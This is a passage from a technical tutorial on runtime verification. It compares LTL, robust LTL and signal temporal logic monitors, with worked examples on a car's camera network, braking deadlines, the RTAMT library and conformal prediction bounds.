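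After expanding the formula in this way, the monitor replaces each basic statement about the current step with its observed value, removes one X from each part that refers to the next step, and simplifies. The rest of the trace must satisfy the resulting formula. If that formula is "false", the run has violated the requirement.

The table applies this to the deadline rule, written D. One vehicle arrives in frame 1 and another in frame 4, but the network reports only the first.

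| Frame | Vehicle arrives | Report | Formula left to satisfy | Verdict, deadline rule | Four-valued verdict, response rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | D ∧ (r ∨ X r) | inconclusive | possibly false |
| 2 | no | yes | D | inconclusive | possibly true |
| 3 | no | no | D | inconclusive | possibly true |
| 4 | yes | no | D ∧ (r ∨ X r) | inconclusive | possibly false |
| 5 | no | no | D ∧ r | inconclusive | possibly false |
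| 6 | no | no | false | false | possibly false |

After frame 4, the network has two frames left in which to report. After frame 5 it has one, so the remaining formula requires r in frame 6. No report comes in that frame, so the violation is final. The three-valued verdict on the response rule is inconclusive in all six rows.

Rewriting avoids building an automaton in advance, but it can miss a violation that is already certain. Suppose one rule requires the network to stay silent once the fallback has taken over, and the response rule requires a report for every vehicle. If a vehicle arrives after the takeover, the remaining formula contains both G ¬r and F r. No trace satisfies both, but neither simplifies to "false" by itself, so the monitor keeps both for as long as the network stays silent. To detect the contradiction, the monitor would have to check at every step whether the remaining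 formula is satisfiable, which is PSPACE-complete. The automaton method does these checks in advance, in step 3. Bauer and colleagues make a similar objection to monitors that track a formula part by part, whose verdicts can depend on which of several equivalent formulas the engineer wrote.

### The size of monitors

Steps 2 and 5 can each increase the size exponentially, so in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi proved that some formulas need monitors that large. An implementation can avoid the second increase by skipping step 5 and tracking during the run which states each machine could be in. This saves memory but requires more work at each step of the run than a deterministic monitor, which only looks up its next state in a table.

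Typical requirements produce monitors far smaller than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues tried their tool on 97 LTL formulas from a survey of specifications that software engineers commonly write. For 54 of them, the monitor could reach a final verdict, and its number of states was about equal to the formula's length. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and found no LTL monitor with more than six states.

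Deadlines also need few states. A monitor for "report within k frames" only has to remember how many frames remain for the oldest unreported vehicle, so k + 2 states are enough. For a deadline of half a second at 30 frames per second, that is 17 states. The number of basic statements can matter more, because a full table has an entry for every combination of their values in every state. Ten statements give 1,024 entries per state. The survey formulas are short, so they provide little evidence about a long contract written as a single formula, and it seems wiser to give each clause its own monitor.

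Some rules take less computation to turn into monitors when they refer to the past. The ordering rule, for example, is equivalent to checking at each refund that an approval has already occurred. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) obtains an exponential improvement in computing the deterministic automaton for formulas that use only past operators. The engineer has to write the rule in that form from the start, because translating between the past and future forms takes a lot of computation.

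### Monitorability

For the other 43 of the 97 formulas, the monitor had a single state that always output "inconclusive". A monitor for the response rule would have the same defect. The rule is a liveness property, so no prefix can refute it. No prefix can confirm it either, because another vehicle may arrive and the network may never report again.

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite continuation of it leads to a verdict of true or false. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. For the response rule, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one.

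The deadline rule is a safety property because a missed deadline makes the prefix bad, as in frame 6 of the table. A monitor can refute this rule but never confirm it, since another vehicle may always arrive. A monitor can both refute and confirm the ordering rule.

Every safety property is monitorable, and so is every co-safety property. A property is co-safety if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, as with "the network eventually reports a vehicle". Bauer and colleagues show that some monitorable properties belong to neither class, contrary to the common belief that only safety properties can be monitored. Their example formula, ((p ∨ q) U s) ∨ G p, fits the car if p means that the lens is clean, q that the wiper is running and s that the car has parked. The formula becomes permanently true once the car parks, provided that the lens was clean or the wiper was running at every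 step before then. It becomes permanently false if the lens is dirty and the wiper is idle at any step before the car parks.

The monitor for this rule can also output "inconclusive" forever, both on runs that satisfy the rule and on runs that violate it. If the car never parks, this happens when the lens stays clean forever, which satisfies the rule, and when the lens is dirty and the wiper runs forever, which violates it. With a safety property, by contrast, a run that never produces the verdict "false" has satisfied the requirement.

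Monitorability is a weak guarantee, since it requires only that a final verdict always remain possible. If an engineer joins the deadline rule and an unrelated response rule with "and", the combined formula is monitorable because a missed deadline can always refute it. But the monitor still can't detect a violation of the response rule alone. Checking the monitorability of each clause separately shows which one needs a deadline.

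### Robust LTL

Vacuous satisfaction is a particular problem for contracts written in LTL. Let *a* mean that the camera's view is clear and *g* mean that the network is meeting its reporting deadline. The contract "if the view is always clear, the network always meets its deadline" is G *a* → G *g*. After a single frame with a blocked view, the three-valued monitor outputs "true" for the rest of the run, whatever the network does. Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues object in *Being Correct Is Not Enough* (2021) that such a specification lets a system behave arbitrarily after the smallest departure from its assumption.

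Tabuada and Neider introduced robust LTL (rLTL), which uses the same formulas as LTL but has five truth values instead of two. Each value is four bits. For G g, the bits record whether g is true always, from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once.

| Behaviour of g over an infinite run | Value of G g |
|---|---|
| Always true | 1111 |
| False at least once, but only finitely often | 0111 |
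| True infinitely often and false infinitely often | 0011 |
| True at least once, but only finitely often | 0001 |
| Never true | 0000 |

An implication has the full value 1111 if its right side has at least the value of its left side, and otherwise it takes the value of the right side. So if the view is blocked in only finitely many frames, the contract has the value 1111 only if the network misses its deadline in at most finitely many frames.

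Mascle and colleagues built runtime monitors for this logic. Each of the verdict's four bits is 0, 1 or "?", where "?" means the prefix doesn't yet determine that bit. Their example is a drone that must fly stably throughout its mission. The verdict starts as ????. A shaky take-off in bad weather changes it to 0???, because "always stable" has already failed. Once the drone stabilises, the verdict becomes 0??1, whereas an LTL monitor would still output only "false".

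The two middle bits in this example stay undetermined, because no prefix can show whether the drone will be stable from some point on, or infinitely often. The contract G a → G g has a similar limit. Once the view has been blocked in at least one frame and the network has met its deadline in at least one, the verdict stays ???1. This is better than an unearned "true", but it doesn't show whether the network's failures are in proportion to the blocked view, and rLTL was chosen to capture that distinction. An engineer can make full use of it before deployment, by checking all infinite runs of a model. For a large class of rLTL formulas, Anevlavis and colleagues do this with automata whose size grows at most in proportion to 3ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula, compared with 2ⁿ for LTL.

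Mascle and colleagues found that all 97 survey formulas are monitorable in rLTL, including the 43 that are not monitorable in LTL. For 76 of the 97, the rLTL monitor also had more distinct outputs than the LTL monitor. For the 54 formulas that are monitorable in both logics, the rLTL monitors were only about 1.5 times as large on average, and none of the rLTL monitors had more than eight states. Building an rLTL monitor took about 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for an LTL monitor, but this matters little because it happens only once, before deployment.

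The monitorability result is limited, since a formula counts as monitorable in rLTL if at least one of the four bits can always still settle. For the response rule, only the last bit ever settles. It becomes 1 as soon as one frame has either had no vehicle arrive or been followed by a report, which happens almost immediately on any road. The other three bits stay at "?" forever, so the engineer still needs a deadline. Mascle and colleagues also construct a formula that is monitorable in LTL but not in rLTL, and they show that a formula can be monitorable in rLTL when its negation is not.

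The five values also do not reflect how long a failure lasts. A network that misses its deadline in one frame and one that misses it in 10,000 frames both get 0111 if they meet it in every later frame. Measuring the size of a violation requires a count of failures or a numerical margin like the one signal temporal logic provides.

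## Signal temporal logic and its monitors

A camera network can report a vehicle on time and still place it 5 metres too far away. In signal temporal logic (STL), an engineer can specify how accurate the reported position must be and by when, and a monitor can measure how far the network is from breaking that requirement. This numerical margin is called robustness. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), Maler and Ničković gave formulas only a true-or-false meaning. In *RTAMT* (2025), Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković credit Fainekos and Pappas (2009) with first giving temporal logic a robustness margin. Donzé and Maler then adapted it to STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010).

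### Formulas over signals

Where LTL has basic statements, STL has inequalities of the form f(x) ≥ 0, in which x stands for the values of the signals at one moment and f is any real-valued function of them. For example, "the position error e is at most 2 metres" becomes 2 − e ≥ 0. The connectives and the operators F, G and U work as in LTL, except that each temporal operator can carry an interval [a, b], counted from the present time t. F[a, b] φ requires φ at some time between t + a and t + b, and G[a, b] φ requires it throughout that window. For φ U[a, b] ψ, the time t′ at which ψ is true must fall in the window, and φ must be true from t until t′. An operator without an interval covers the rest of the run. With d for the distance to the vehicle in metres and time in seconds, a guarantee for the camera network is

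G(d ≤ 40 → F[0, 0.5] (e ≤ 2)).

Whenever a vehicle is within 40 metres, the position error must fall to 2 metres or less within half a second. The formula allows the error to rise again, but the outer "always" applies the requirement at every moment, so the error can't stay above 2 metres for longer than half a second at a time. To make each correct position last, an engineer could write F[0, 0.5] G[0, 0.3] (e ≤ 2), which also requires the error to stay at or below 2 metres for 0.3 seconds.

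A simulator can supply the true position needed to compute e, but on the road another sensor has to estimate it.

### Robustness

The robustness of a formula at time t is a number, computed from the inequalities upwards.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the value of f(x) at time t |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign changed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
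| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a, b] φ | the smallest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a, b] φ | the largest value of φ between t + a and t + b |

The rule for "until" combines these. For each time t′ in the window, the monitor takes the smaller of the value of ψ at t′ and the smallest value of φ before t′. The robustness is the largest result over all t′.

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) gives the example formula (x ≥ 0) U[4, 9] ¬(x ≥ 10). The signal x is 3 at time 0, 11 at time 5, −2 at time 7 and −3 at time 10. From time 0, two samples fall in the window. At time 5, x is 1 above the limit of 10, which gives −1. At time 7, x is 12 below the limit, but the smallest earlier value of x was 3, which gives 3. The robustness is the larger of these, 3. From time 7, the window runs from 11 to 16 and contains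 no samples, so the definition gives minus infinity even though the recording had already stopped and shows no violation in that window. Engineers who analyse recorded drives should therefore ignore the robustness values near the end of each recording.

A positive robustness value means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means it violates it. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) counts zero as satisfied, while Koll and colleagues call it inconclusive. The second reading is safer because when a formula has robustness zero, so does its negation, and they cannot both be true.

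### The detector's guarantee in numbers

Suppose a vehicle is 30 metres away and the monitor compares its reported and true positions ten times a second. The margin at each sample is 2 − e.

| Time | Error, run A | Margin, run A | Error, run B | Margin, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 3.0 m | −1.0 m | 3.1 m | −1.1 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.6 m | −0.6 m | 2.9 m | −0.9 m |
| 0.2 s | 2.4 m | −0.4 m | 2.7 m | −0.7 m |
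| 0.3 s | 1.7 m | 0.3 m | 2.6 m | −0.6 m |
| 0.4 s | 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 2.5 m | −0.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 2.4 m | −0.4 m |

"Eventually" takes the largest margin, which is +1.0 metres in run A and −0.4 metres in run B. The implication d ≤ 40 → … means "d > 40, or …", so its robustness is the larger of d − 40 and this margin. At 30 metres, d − 40 is −10, which is smaller than the margin in either run, so the robustness equals the margin. The network meets its guarantee in run A with 1 metre to spare and misses it in run B by 0.4 metres.

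The size of the number shows how large the measurement error can be without changing the verdict. If the reference position is accurate only to within half a metre, the true error at the end of run B could be 1.9 metres, so the network may have met its guarantee. The same half-metre inaccuracy would not change the verdict on run A.

Donzé and Maler also defined a time margin, which measures how far a signal would have to shift earlier or later to change the verdict. In run A the error first falls below 2 metres at 0.3 seconds, so the network meets its deadline 0.2 seconds early.

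A margin is also useful in testing, because a search program can use it to tell which passing tests came closest to failure. A true-or-false verdict would be the same for all of them. Yamaguchi and colleagues connected a monitor to a simulated aircraft elevator control system and let an optimizer vary the pilot's commands to lower the robustness.

### Margins that mix different quantities

Now suppose that the vehicle in run B is 39.9 metres away when the window starts. The robustness is the larger of 39.9 − 40 = −0.1 and −0.4, which is −0.1 metres. The network's errors are the same, but the violation looks a quarter as large because the robustness now measures how close the vehicle was to being out of range, not how well the network performed. At 55 metres the robustness is at least +15 metres, however badly the network performs, because the guarantee does not yet apply.

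Interface-aware STL, an extension that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe, corrects this by marking each variable as an input or an output. It gives two values:

- Output robustness treats the inputs as fixed. An inequality that involves only inputs counts as plus infinity if it is true and minus infinity if it is false, so it can never supply the margin.
- Input vacuity measures how far the inputs could change before the requirement starts to depend on the outputs.

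With distance as the input and position error as the output, run B has an output robustness of −0.4 metres at both 30 and 39.9 metres. For the vehicle at 55 metres, the output robustness is plus infinity, which marks the satisfaction as vacuous. The input vacuity is 15 metres. Contracts need to separate vacuous satisfaction from the non-vacuous kind, because a monitor that uses ordinary robustness would give its highest values when the contract requires nothing of the network.

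Units cause a similar problem. Suppose a rule requires a speed of at most 15 m/s and a gap of at least 24.5 metres, and the car is travelling at 14.5 m/s with a gap of 25.5 metres. The margins are 0.5 for speed and 1 for the gap, so the robustness is 0.5 and speed looks like the tighter limit. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin is 1.8, so the robustness becomes 1 and the gap looks tighter. The verdict is the same in both cases. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, stress that the choice of function in each inequality is an integral part of the formula, because different functions give different robustness values. Engineers can divide each margin by a deviation that they consider equally serious, for example 1 m/s and 3 metres, but choosing these deviations requires a judgement about danger that is outside the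 logic.

### Waiting for the window to close

When a vehicle comes within 40 metres, the formula's final value is not yet known, because it depends on whether the position error falls within the next half second. The car travels 7.5 metres in that time. The intervals of nested temporal operators add up, so the version that requires the error to stay low for 0.3 seconds can take 0.8 seconds to evaluate, or 12 metres of travel.

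*Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2023) calls this waiting time the future-reach of a formula. Their logic puts time intervals on true-or-false statements, but the problem is the same. In their example, a program looks for a formula that separates simulated drives with a collision from those without one. The shortest is "from any moment, the vehicle brakes within three seconds", which takes three seconds to check. A longer formula, "if an obstacle is within the unsafe distance, the vehicle brakes within one second", separates the same drives and takes only one second to check. Because the shortest formula may not be the quickest to check, their tool searches for the shortest one whose future-reach stays below a chosen limit.

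Many verdicts are certain before the window closes. Deshmukh and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on the final robustness over every possible continuation of the signal. They use the ordinary rules, except that a sample that hasn't arrived contributes its whole range of possible values. A position error can't be less than zero, so no future margin can be greater than 2 metres. The bounds for the two runs develop as follows.

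| Samples seen up to | Bounds, run A | Bounds, run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | −1.0 to 2.0 m | −1.1 to 2.0 m |
| 0.1 s | −0.6 to 2.0 m | −0.9 to 2.0 m |
| 0.2 s | −0.4 to 2.0 m | −0.7 to 2.0 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.3 to 2.0 m | −0.6 to 2.0 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.8 to 2.0 m | −0.5 to 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 m | −0.4 m |

In run A the lower bound becomes positive at 0.3 seconds, so the monitor can report success 0.2 seconds early. In run B it has to wait until the deadline, because the last sample could still have had no error. An "eventually" requirement can succeed early but fails only at its deadline, and the reverse is true of an "always" requirement. The late failure verdict is a drawback for safety monitoring, because violations of a detection deadline are the verdicts most needed early.

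The algorithm of Deshmukh and colleagues keeps a list of bounds for each part of the formula and updates only the entries that a new sample affects. It finds the smallest or largest value in a moving window without searching the whole window again. For an "always" with no time limit over a single inequality, it needs to store only the smallest margin so far. They tested it on automotive models and on an automatic grader for an online course. Stopping each simulation as soon as the verdict was certain saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time in most experiments, while the monitor itself added less than 1%.

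### One moment hides the others

A minimum or maximum over time equals the value at a single moment. If the errors in run A had been 9 metres for the first five samples and 1.0 metre at the last, the robustness would still be +1.0 metres, although the planner would have had a badly wrong position for almost the whole half second.

The outer "always" hides more information over a long run. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. The speed passes 10 at time 20, and by time 30 the upper bound on robustness has fallen to −5. It stays there for the rest of the run because new samples can't raise an upper bound. The monitor therefore doesn't show that the speed returns below the limit at time 35, or that the vehicle breaks the limit again between times 40 and 45.

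Earlier researchers restarted the monitor after a violation, which separates the two episodes but still hides the recovery within each one. Zhang and colleagues instead check at every moment whether the current sample contributes to a violation. Their first monitor outputs yes or no, and their second outputs how far the sample is from contributing. The ordinary bounds can be calculated from the second monitor's output, so it loses no information, and in their experiments it took little more time than existing monitors.

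For the camera network, a simpler remedy is to drop the outer "always" and calculate the robustness of the half-second requirement at each frame. A log of these values shows every violation and recovery. This change doesn't help with the 9-metre errors, because the maximum inside each window still hides them. Excluding them requires a separate requirement, for example that the error never exceeds 5 metres while a vehicle is within range.

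### Past-time formulas and RTAMT

STL also has operators that refer to the past. O[a, b] φ ("once") means that φ was true at some time between b and a seconds ago, and H[a, b] φ ("historically") means that it was true throughout that period. A monitor can evaluate a formula that uses only these temporal operators immediately, because the data it needs have already arrived.

RTAMT, an open-source library from Toyota's research institute and the Austrian Institute of Technology, works with such formulas. It first breaks the text of the specification into a tree of subformulas. If the specification refers to the future, and all of its future intervals are bounded, the library rewrites it in terms of the past, a step called pastification. The half-second requirement d ≤ 40 → F[0, 0.5] (e ≤ 2) becomes

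O[0.5, 0.5] (d ≤ 40) → O[0, 0.5] (e ≤ 2).

If a vehicle was within 40 metres exactly half a second ago, the rewritten formula requires the error to have been 2 metres or less at some time since. At each new sample, RTAMT evaluates the tree from the leaves up and returns the robustness. The rewriting doesn't produce a verdict earlier, because each value describes a window that began half a second ago. Unlike the bounds above, the rewritten formula also gives no early answer when the network succeeds quickly.

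Past-time formulas avoid the delay only if the engineer places the trigger at the end of the window. One such rule is "the car may exceed 10 m/s only if the position error has been 2 metres or less at some time in the last half second", or

v > 10 → O[0, 0.5] (e ≤ 2),

where v is the car's speed. The monitor detects a violation in the same frame in which it occurs. This is a different requirement from the original one. It limits what the car may do without recent accurate information, and an engineer can often find a rule of this kind when a verdict has to come quickly.

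The speed of the *RTAMT* library depends on the length of the window. In their earlier paper on the library, Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020) measured how long one update of a simple "always" formula took on a laptop.

| Window | C++ version | Python version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples | 0.14 ms | 0.23 ms |
| 10,000 samples | 0.8 ms | 29 ms |
| 1,000,000 samples | 46 ms | 72 s |

The later paper reports that the C++ version is more than about ten times as fast as the Python version, and that the slowest case takes about 0.5 milliseconds per sample. The detector's window holds 6 samples and a new frame arrives every 100 milliseconds, so either version would be fast enough. At that frame rate, a window of a million samples would cover almost 28 hours.

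Waiting for data delays a monitor's result far more than computing it does. Yamaguchi and colleagues monitored a simulated household robot, and their requirement for its perception has the same form as the detector's guarantee. At every moment in a 7-second window, the position error must fall below 0.1 metres within the next 5 seconds. RTAMT needs 12 seconds of data to compute each value, but because it starts a new window at every sample, it reports a lasting perception failure 5 seconds after the failure begins. The robot moves at no more than 0.22 m/s, so it covers at most 1.1 metres in that time, while a car at 15 m/s would cover 75 metres.

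### Why robustness is not a probability

A margin of +1.0 metres in one run doesn't show how likely the network is to meet its guarantee in the next. Even the average over many runs can mislead. Bartocci and colleagues simulated a chemical system in which the number of molecules of one substance settles at either a high or a low level. The requirement was that the number reach 300 within 10 time units and then stay there for 15. The system met this requirement with probability 0.4552. Robustness averaged +169.89 in the successful runs and −239.52 in the others. On its own, the overall average of −53.15 would suggest that the system usually fails by a moderate amount.

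For the camera network, a steady margin of 0.3 metres may be safer than an average margin of 1 metre that varies widely between runs. To make a statement about probability, an engineer needs data on how the margin varies.

### Prediction with a stated error rate

A monitor can shorten the wait by predicting the rest of the signal. A prediction may be wrong, though, and a trained predictor is itself a learned component. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, solve part of this problem with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a bound on its next one. It works with any predictor, including a neural network. Their direct method has five steps:

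1. Record a number of complete runs, and use some of them to train a program that predicts the rest of a run from its beginning.
2. On each of the k remaining runs, calculate the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. A large positive difference means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ.
4. Sort the k differences from smallest to largest and let C be the one in position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
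5. During a new run, predict the robustness and subtract C.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual robustness is no lower than the result. If the result is positive, the monitor can report that the run will satisfy the formula.

Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration runs and chooses δ = 0.05. C is then the 95th smallest difference, say 0.6 metres. If the monitor predicts a robustness of +0.9 metres after 0.2 seconds, the bound is +0.3 metres, so the monitor can give a verdict 0.3 seconds before the window closes. A prediction of +0.4 metres gives a bound of −0.2 metres, which is inconclusive because the guarantee may still hold.

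The proof ranks the new run's difference among those of the calibration runs. If the new run is of the same kind as the calibration runs, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it falls within the first 95 at least 95% of the time. The precise condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the runs would not change their joint probabilities. Lindemann and colleagues assume the stronger condition that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, but Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* that exchangeability is enough. Successive frames of one drive meet neither condition because they resemble their neighbours, so each calibration item has to be a separate run.

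High confidence requires many calibration runs. With δ = 0.05, the engineer needs at least 19, because with fewer the position in step 4 lies beyond the end of the list and there is no finite bound. For a failure probability of one in a million, the engineer would need at least 999,999.

The coverage is also an average over all runs, as Lindemann and colleagues point out. If 90% of runs take place by day and the bound holds in 99% of those, it can hold in as few as 59% of the runs at dusk and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee also covers only a single prediction at a fixed point in a run. A monitor that makes a new prediction at every frame has many chances to be wrong, so the 95% doesn't extend to the whole drive. With one prediction per run, at most 5% of all runs can receive the monitor's assurance and then violate the formula. If the monitor rarely gives that assurance, these violations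 could make up a large share of the runs that receive it.

Lindemann and colleagues also give an indirect method, which first bounds each future state and then calculates the lowest robustness those bounds allow. Zhao and colleagues call this method interpretable, since an engineer can see which state lowers the robustness and when. The bounds must hold for all the future states at once, which tends to make the result more cautious.

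### When the road differs from the calibration runs

Developers often calibrate in a simulator and then drive on real roads, where exchangeability fails. Zhao and colleagues keep a guarantee by assuming a known limit ε on how far apart the two distributions are. One measure they allow is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. With this measure, their formula simplifies to moving C from position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ to position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉. For 99 runs, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the monitor uses the 98th smallest difference instead of the 95th.

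*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) compared the two versions on data with a known shift. A neural network trained on 500 runs predicted the next five time steps. Over 50 experiments, only the version that allows for the shift reached the target of 80% coverage.

The formula also limits how much shift the method can handle, because if ε is as large as δ, the position again lies beyond the end of the list and no finite bound exists. If it rains in 2% of the calibration runs and in 12% of real drives, the total variation is at least 0.10, and no number of runs can give a 95% guarantee. An 80% guarantee remains possible if rain is the only difference, but a 20% failure rate is far too high for a car's only protection against a collision. The engineer also has to know ε before the car is on the road, and calibration runs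 from the simulator cannot reveal it.

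## Choosing between the two logics

Take the requirement "brake within 0.5 seconds of danger". Let danger mean that the car, travelling at 15 m/s, is 30 metres or less from the stationary vehicle, which is just enough room to stop after a half-second delay. Let braking mean a brake pressure of at least 80 bar. With d for the distance and p for the pressure, the STL formula is

G(d ≤ 30 → F[0, 0.5] (p ≥ 80)).

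In LTL, the two inequalities become basic statements, "danger" and "brake", and the deadline becomes a number of steps. At 10 samples per second the formula is

G(danger → (brake ∨ X(brake ∨ X(brake ∨ X(brake ∨ X(brake ∨ X brake)))))).

The formula has five nested "next" operators but covers six samples, because the current sample counts too. *Property-based testing for Spark Streaming* (2018) gives a rule for expanding such deadlines automatically, which rewrites "φ within t steps" as "φ now, or φ within t − 1 steps from the next step on". The rule counts the current step as step 1, so t is 6 for this deadline. Entering 5 would make the deadline 0.1 seconds too short.

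At 100 samples per second, the LTL formula needs fifty nested operators, while the STL formula stays the same. *On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic* (2009) shows how to avoid the nesting by naming each inner part. This makes the formula easier to lay out on a page, but the number of definitions still grows with the sampling rate.

LTL's dependence on the sampling rate is also a risk after deployment. If a new sensor takes 100 samples per second and the old LTL formula is kept, five steps last 0.05 seconds and the monitor raises false alarms. At 5 samples per second, five steps last one second, in which the car travels 15 metres instead of 7.5. Lost samples also make the five steps last longer. An STL monitor that reads a time stamp with each sample avoids these errors.

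| | LTL | STL |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Steps; the formula changes with the sampling rate | Seconds; the formula stays the same |
| Values | True or false; a separate program applies the thresholds | Real numbers; the thresholds are in the formula |
| Verdict | True, false or inconclusive | The same, plus a margin |
| Monitor memory for the braking rule | 7 states at 10 samples per second, 52 at 100 | Up to 12 stored numbers at 10 samples per second, 102 at 100 |
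| Ease of review | Short for rules about order, long for deadlines | Short for deadlines, but the reader must check units and intervals |

An STL monitor has to keep the recent values of both signals to calculate a margin, whereas the LTL monitor only counts down to the deadline. If the engineer wants only a true-or-false answer from regular samples, the same countdown is enough for STL.

### What a true-or-false statement hides

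The planner needs a report while at least 24.5 metres of road remain. Suppose one report arrives at 24.4 metres and another at 14.5. With immediate full braking, the car stops in time in the first case and hits the vehicle at about 9 m/s in the second. An LTL monitor whose only input is whether the report came in time returns false in both cases. An STL monitor returns margins of −0.1 and −10 metres.

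Robust LTL does not recover this difference, because its basic statements are only true or false. Anevlavis and colleagues therefore regard its five values and STL's margin as complementary. An engineer who must use LTL can add statements for more thresholds, such as "at least 22.5 metres remain", which separates the two reports but gives only coarse grades.

Replacing an inequality with a name also moves part of the requirement out of the formula. A reviewer who reads "danger → …" cannot see whether danger begins at 30 metres or at 20, so the program that computes "danger" needs its own review.

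### What sampling hides

Suppose the brake pressure falls below 80 bar for 0.03 seconds. At 10 samples per second with random timing, the chance that a sample falls within the drop is 30%. Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, give a similar example, in which a statement is true for a quarter of a sampling period, so most choices of sampling times miss it.

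STL has the same problem because its monitor receives the same samples, even though the logic is defined over continuous time. Even the continuous-time mode of the RTAMT library assumes that a signal keeps each value until the next sample, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues.

Furia and Rossi rule out missed events by assuming that the basic statements never change faster than the sampling period. The timing is still uncertain by up to one period at each end of an interval. In the braking rule, danger may begin just after a sample, so the monitor first detects it 0.1 seconds later and then allows another 0.5 seconds. A car that starts to brake after 0.6 seconds can pass the check. It has 21 metres left, needs 22.5 to stop, and hits the vehicle at almost 4 m/s. To enforce the real half-second deadline at this sampling rate, the engineer has to write 0.4 seconds in STL or four nested "next"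 operators in LTL.

Rounding causes a further error when the deadline is not a whole number of samples. At 25 samples per second, half a second is 12.5 periods. Furia and Rossi round "eventually" intervals up, here to 13 periods, or 0.52 seconds, so the monitor accepts a car that brakes slightly late. Rounding down to 12 periods, or 0.48 seconds, may reject a car that brakes on time, but for a safety monitor a false alarm is usually better than a missed violation.

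### Translating STL into LTL

A bounded STL formula has an equivalent LTL formula if samples arrive at a fixed rate, every interval starts and ends on a multiple of the sampling period, and only the sampled values matter. Each inequality becomes an atomic proposition, and each interval becomes a set of nested "next" operators, as in the braking rule.

*Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the nesting by translating deadlines with a counter j, which advances by one at each sample. The translation stores the counter's value as j₀ when a deadline starts. "Brake within five samples" becomes "eventually, brake is true while j is between j₀ and j₀ + 5". At 100 samples per second, the 5 becomes 50 and the rest of the formula stays the same. Overlapping deadlines each need their own j₀, but only a limited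 number are active at any time.

Roop and colleagues prove that the original and translated formulas agree if no signal changes between samples. In their abstract they also call this condition necessary, but they prove only that it is sufficient. The condition is stronger than necessary, because a speed that drifts from 12 to 13 m/s between samples violates it without affecting the verdict on a limit of 15 m/s.

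They also suggest that meeting the Nyquist criterion, which requires at least two samples per cycle of a signal's highest frequency, ensures that the monitor misses no relevant change. This is doubtful, because the criterion concerns reconstructing the whole signal, while the monitor checks only the samples. A signal that swings between −1 and 1 twice a second meets the criterion at 10 samples per second. Yet every sample can stay below 0.81, so the signal would appear to stay within an upper limit of 0.9.

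The main reason to translate STL into LTL is to prove before deployment that a model meets its requirements. No algorithm can decide in general whether a continuous-time model satisfies an STL formula, but LTL model checkers can decide the question for any model with finitely many states. Roop and colleagues used the model checker SPIN on a model of the human heart. One requirement was that the ventricles activate between 180 and 240 milliseconds after the atria. Writing this in LTL at 1,000 samples per second would take 240 nested "next" operators. With the counter, SPIN confirmed the requirement in about 66 seconds.

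The translation drops the margin and everything that happens between samples. To keep the number of states finite, Roop and colleagues also round each value to three decimal places, so the proof is exact only for the rounded values.

### Three contracts

STL suits physical limits, such as the camera network's 2-metre position error, because they concern measured quantities for which a margin is useful.

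LTL is the better choice for rules about order and permission, such as "no refund before approval". The approval may come after a second or a day, so the rule needs no clock. An engineer could encode each event in STL as a signal that is 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Every violation would then have the same margin, −0.5, whether the refund was for €5 or €5,000.

Other contracts need both. Suppose the car enters a degraded mode when mud blocks the camera. After two seconds in this mode its speed must be at most 10 m/s, and it may not leave the mode until the camera passes a self-test:

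- G(H[0, 2] degraded → v ≤ 10)
- G(degraded → (degraded W passed))

Here H means "throughout the past interval" and W means "weak until". The speed rule belongs in STL and the self-test rule in LTL, so the simplest design runs two monitors and treats the contract as violated if either reports a violation.

In the speed rule, however, the mode can hide the size of a violation, just as distance did for the camera network's position error. If the car is still travelling at 14 m/s after three seconds in degraded mode, ordinary robustness is −0.5, which comes from encoding the mode as 0 or 1. Interface-aware STL, with the mode marked as an input, gives −4 m/s.

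A mixed contract does not always need STL. For example, Roop and colleagues checked a requirement that a pedestrian crossing's walk signal come on within two to five steps if the cars have a green light and at least two pedestrians are waiting. It combines a mode, a count and a deadline, but all three can be expressed in whole numbers. SPIN found in 1.6 seconds that the model violates the requirement.

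### Languages between the two

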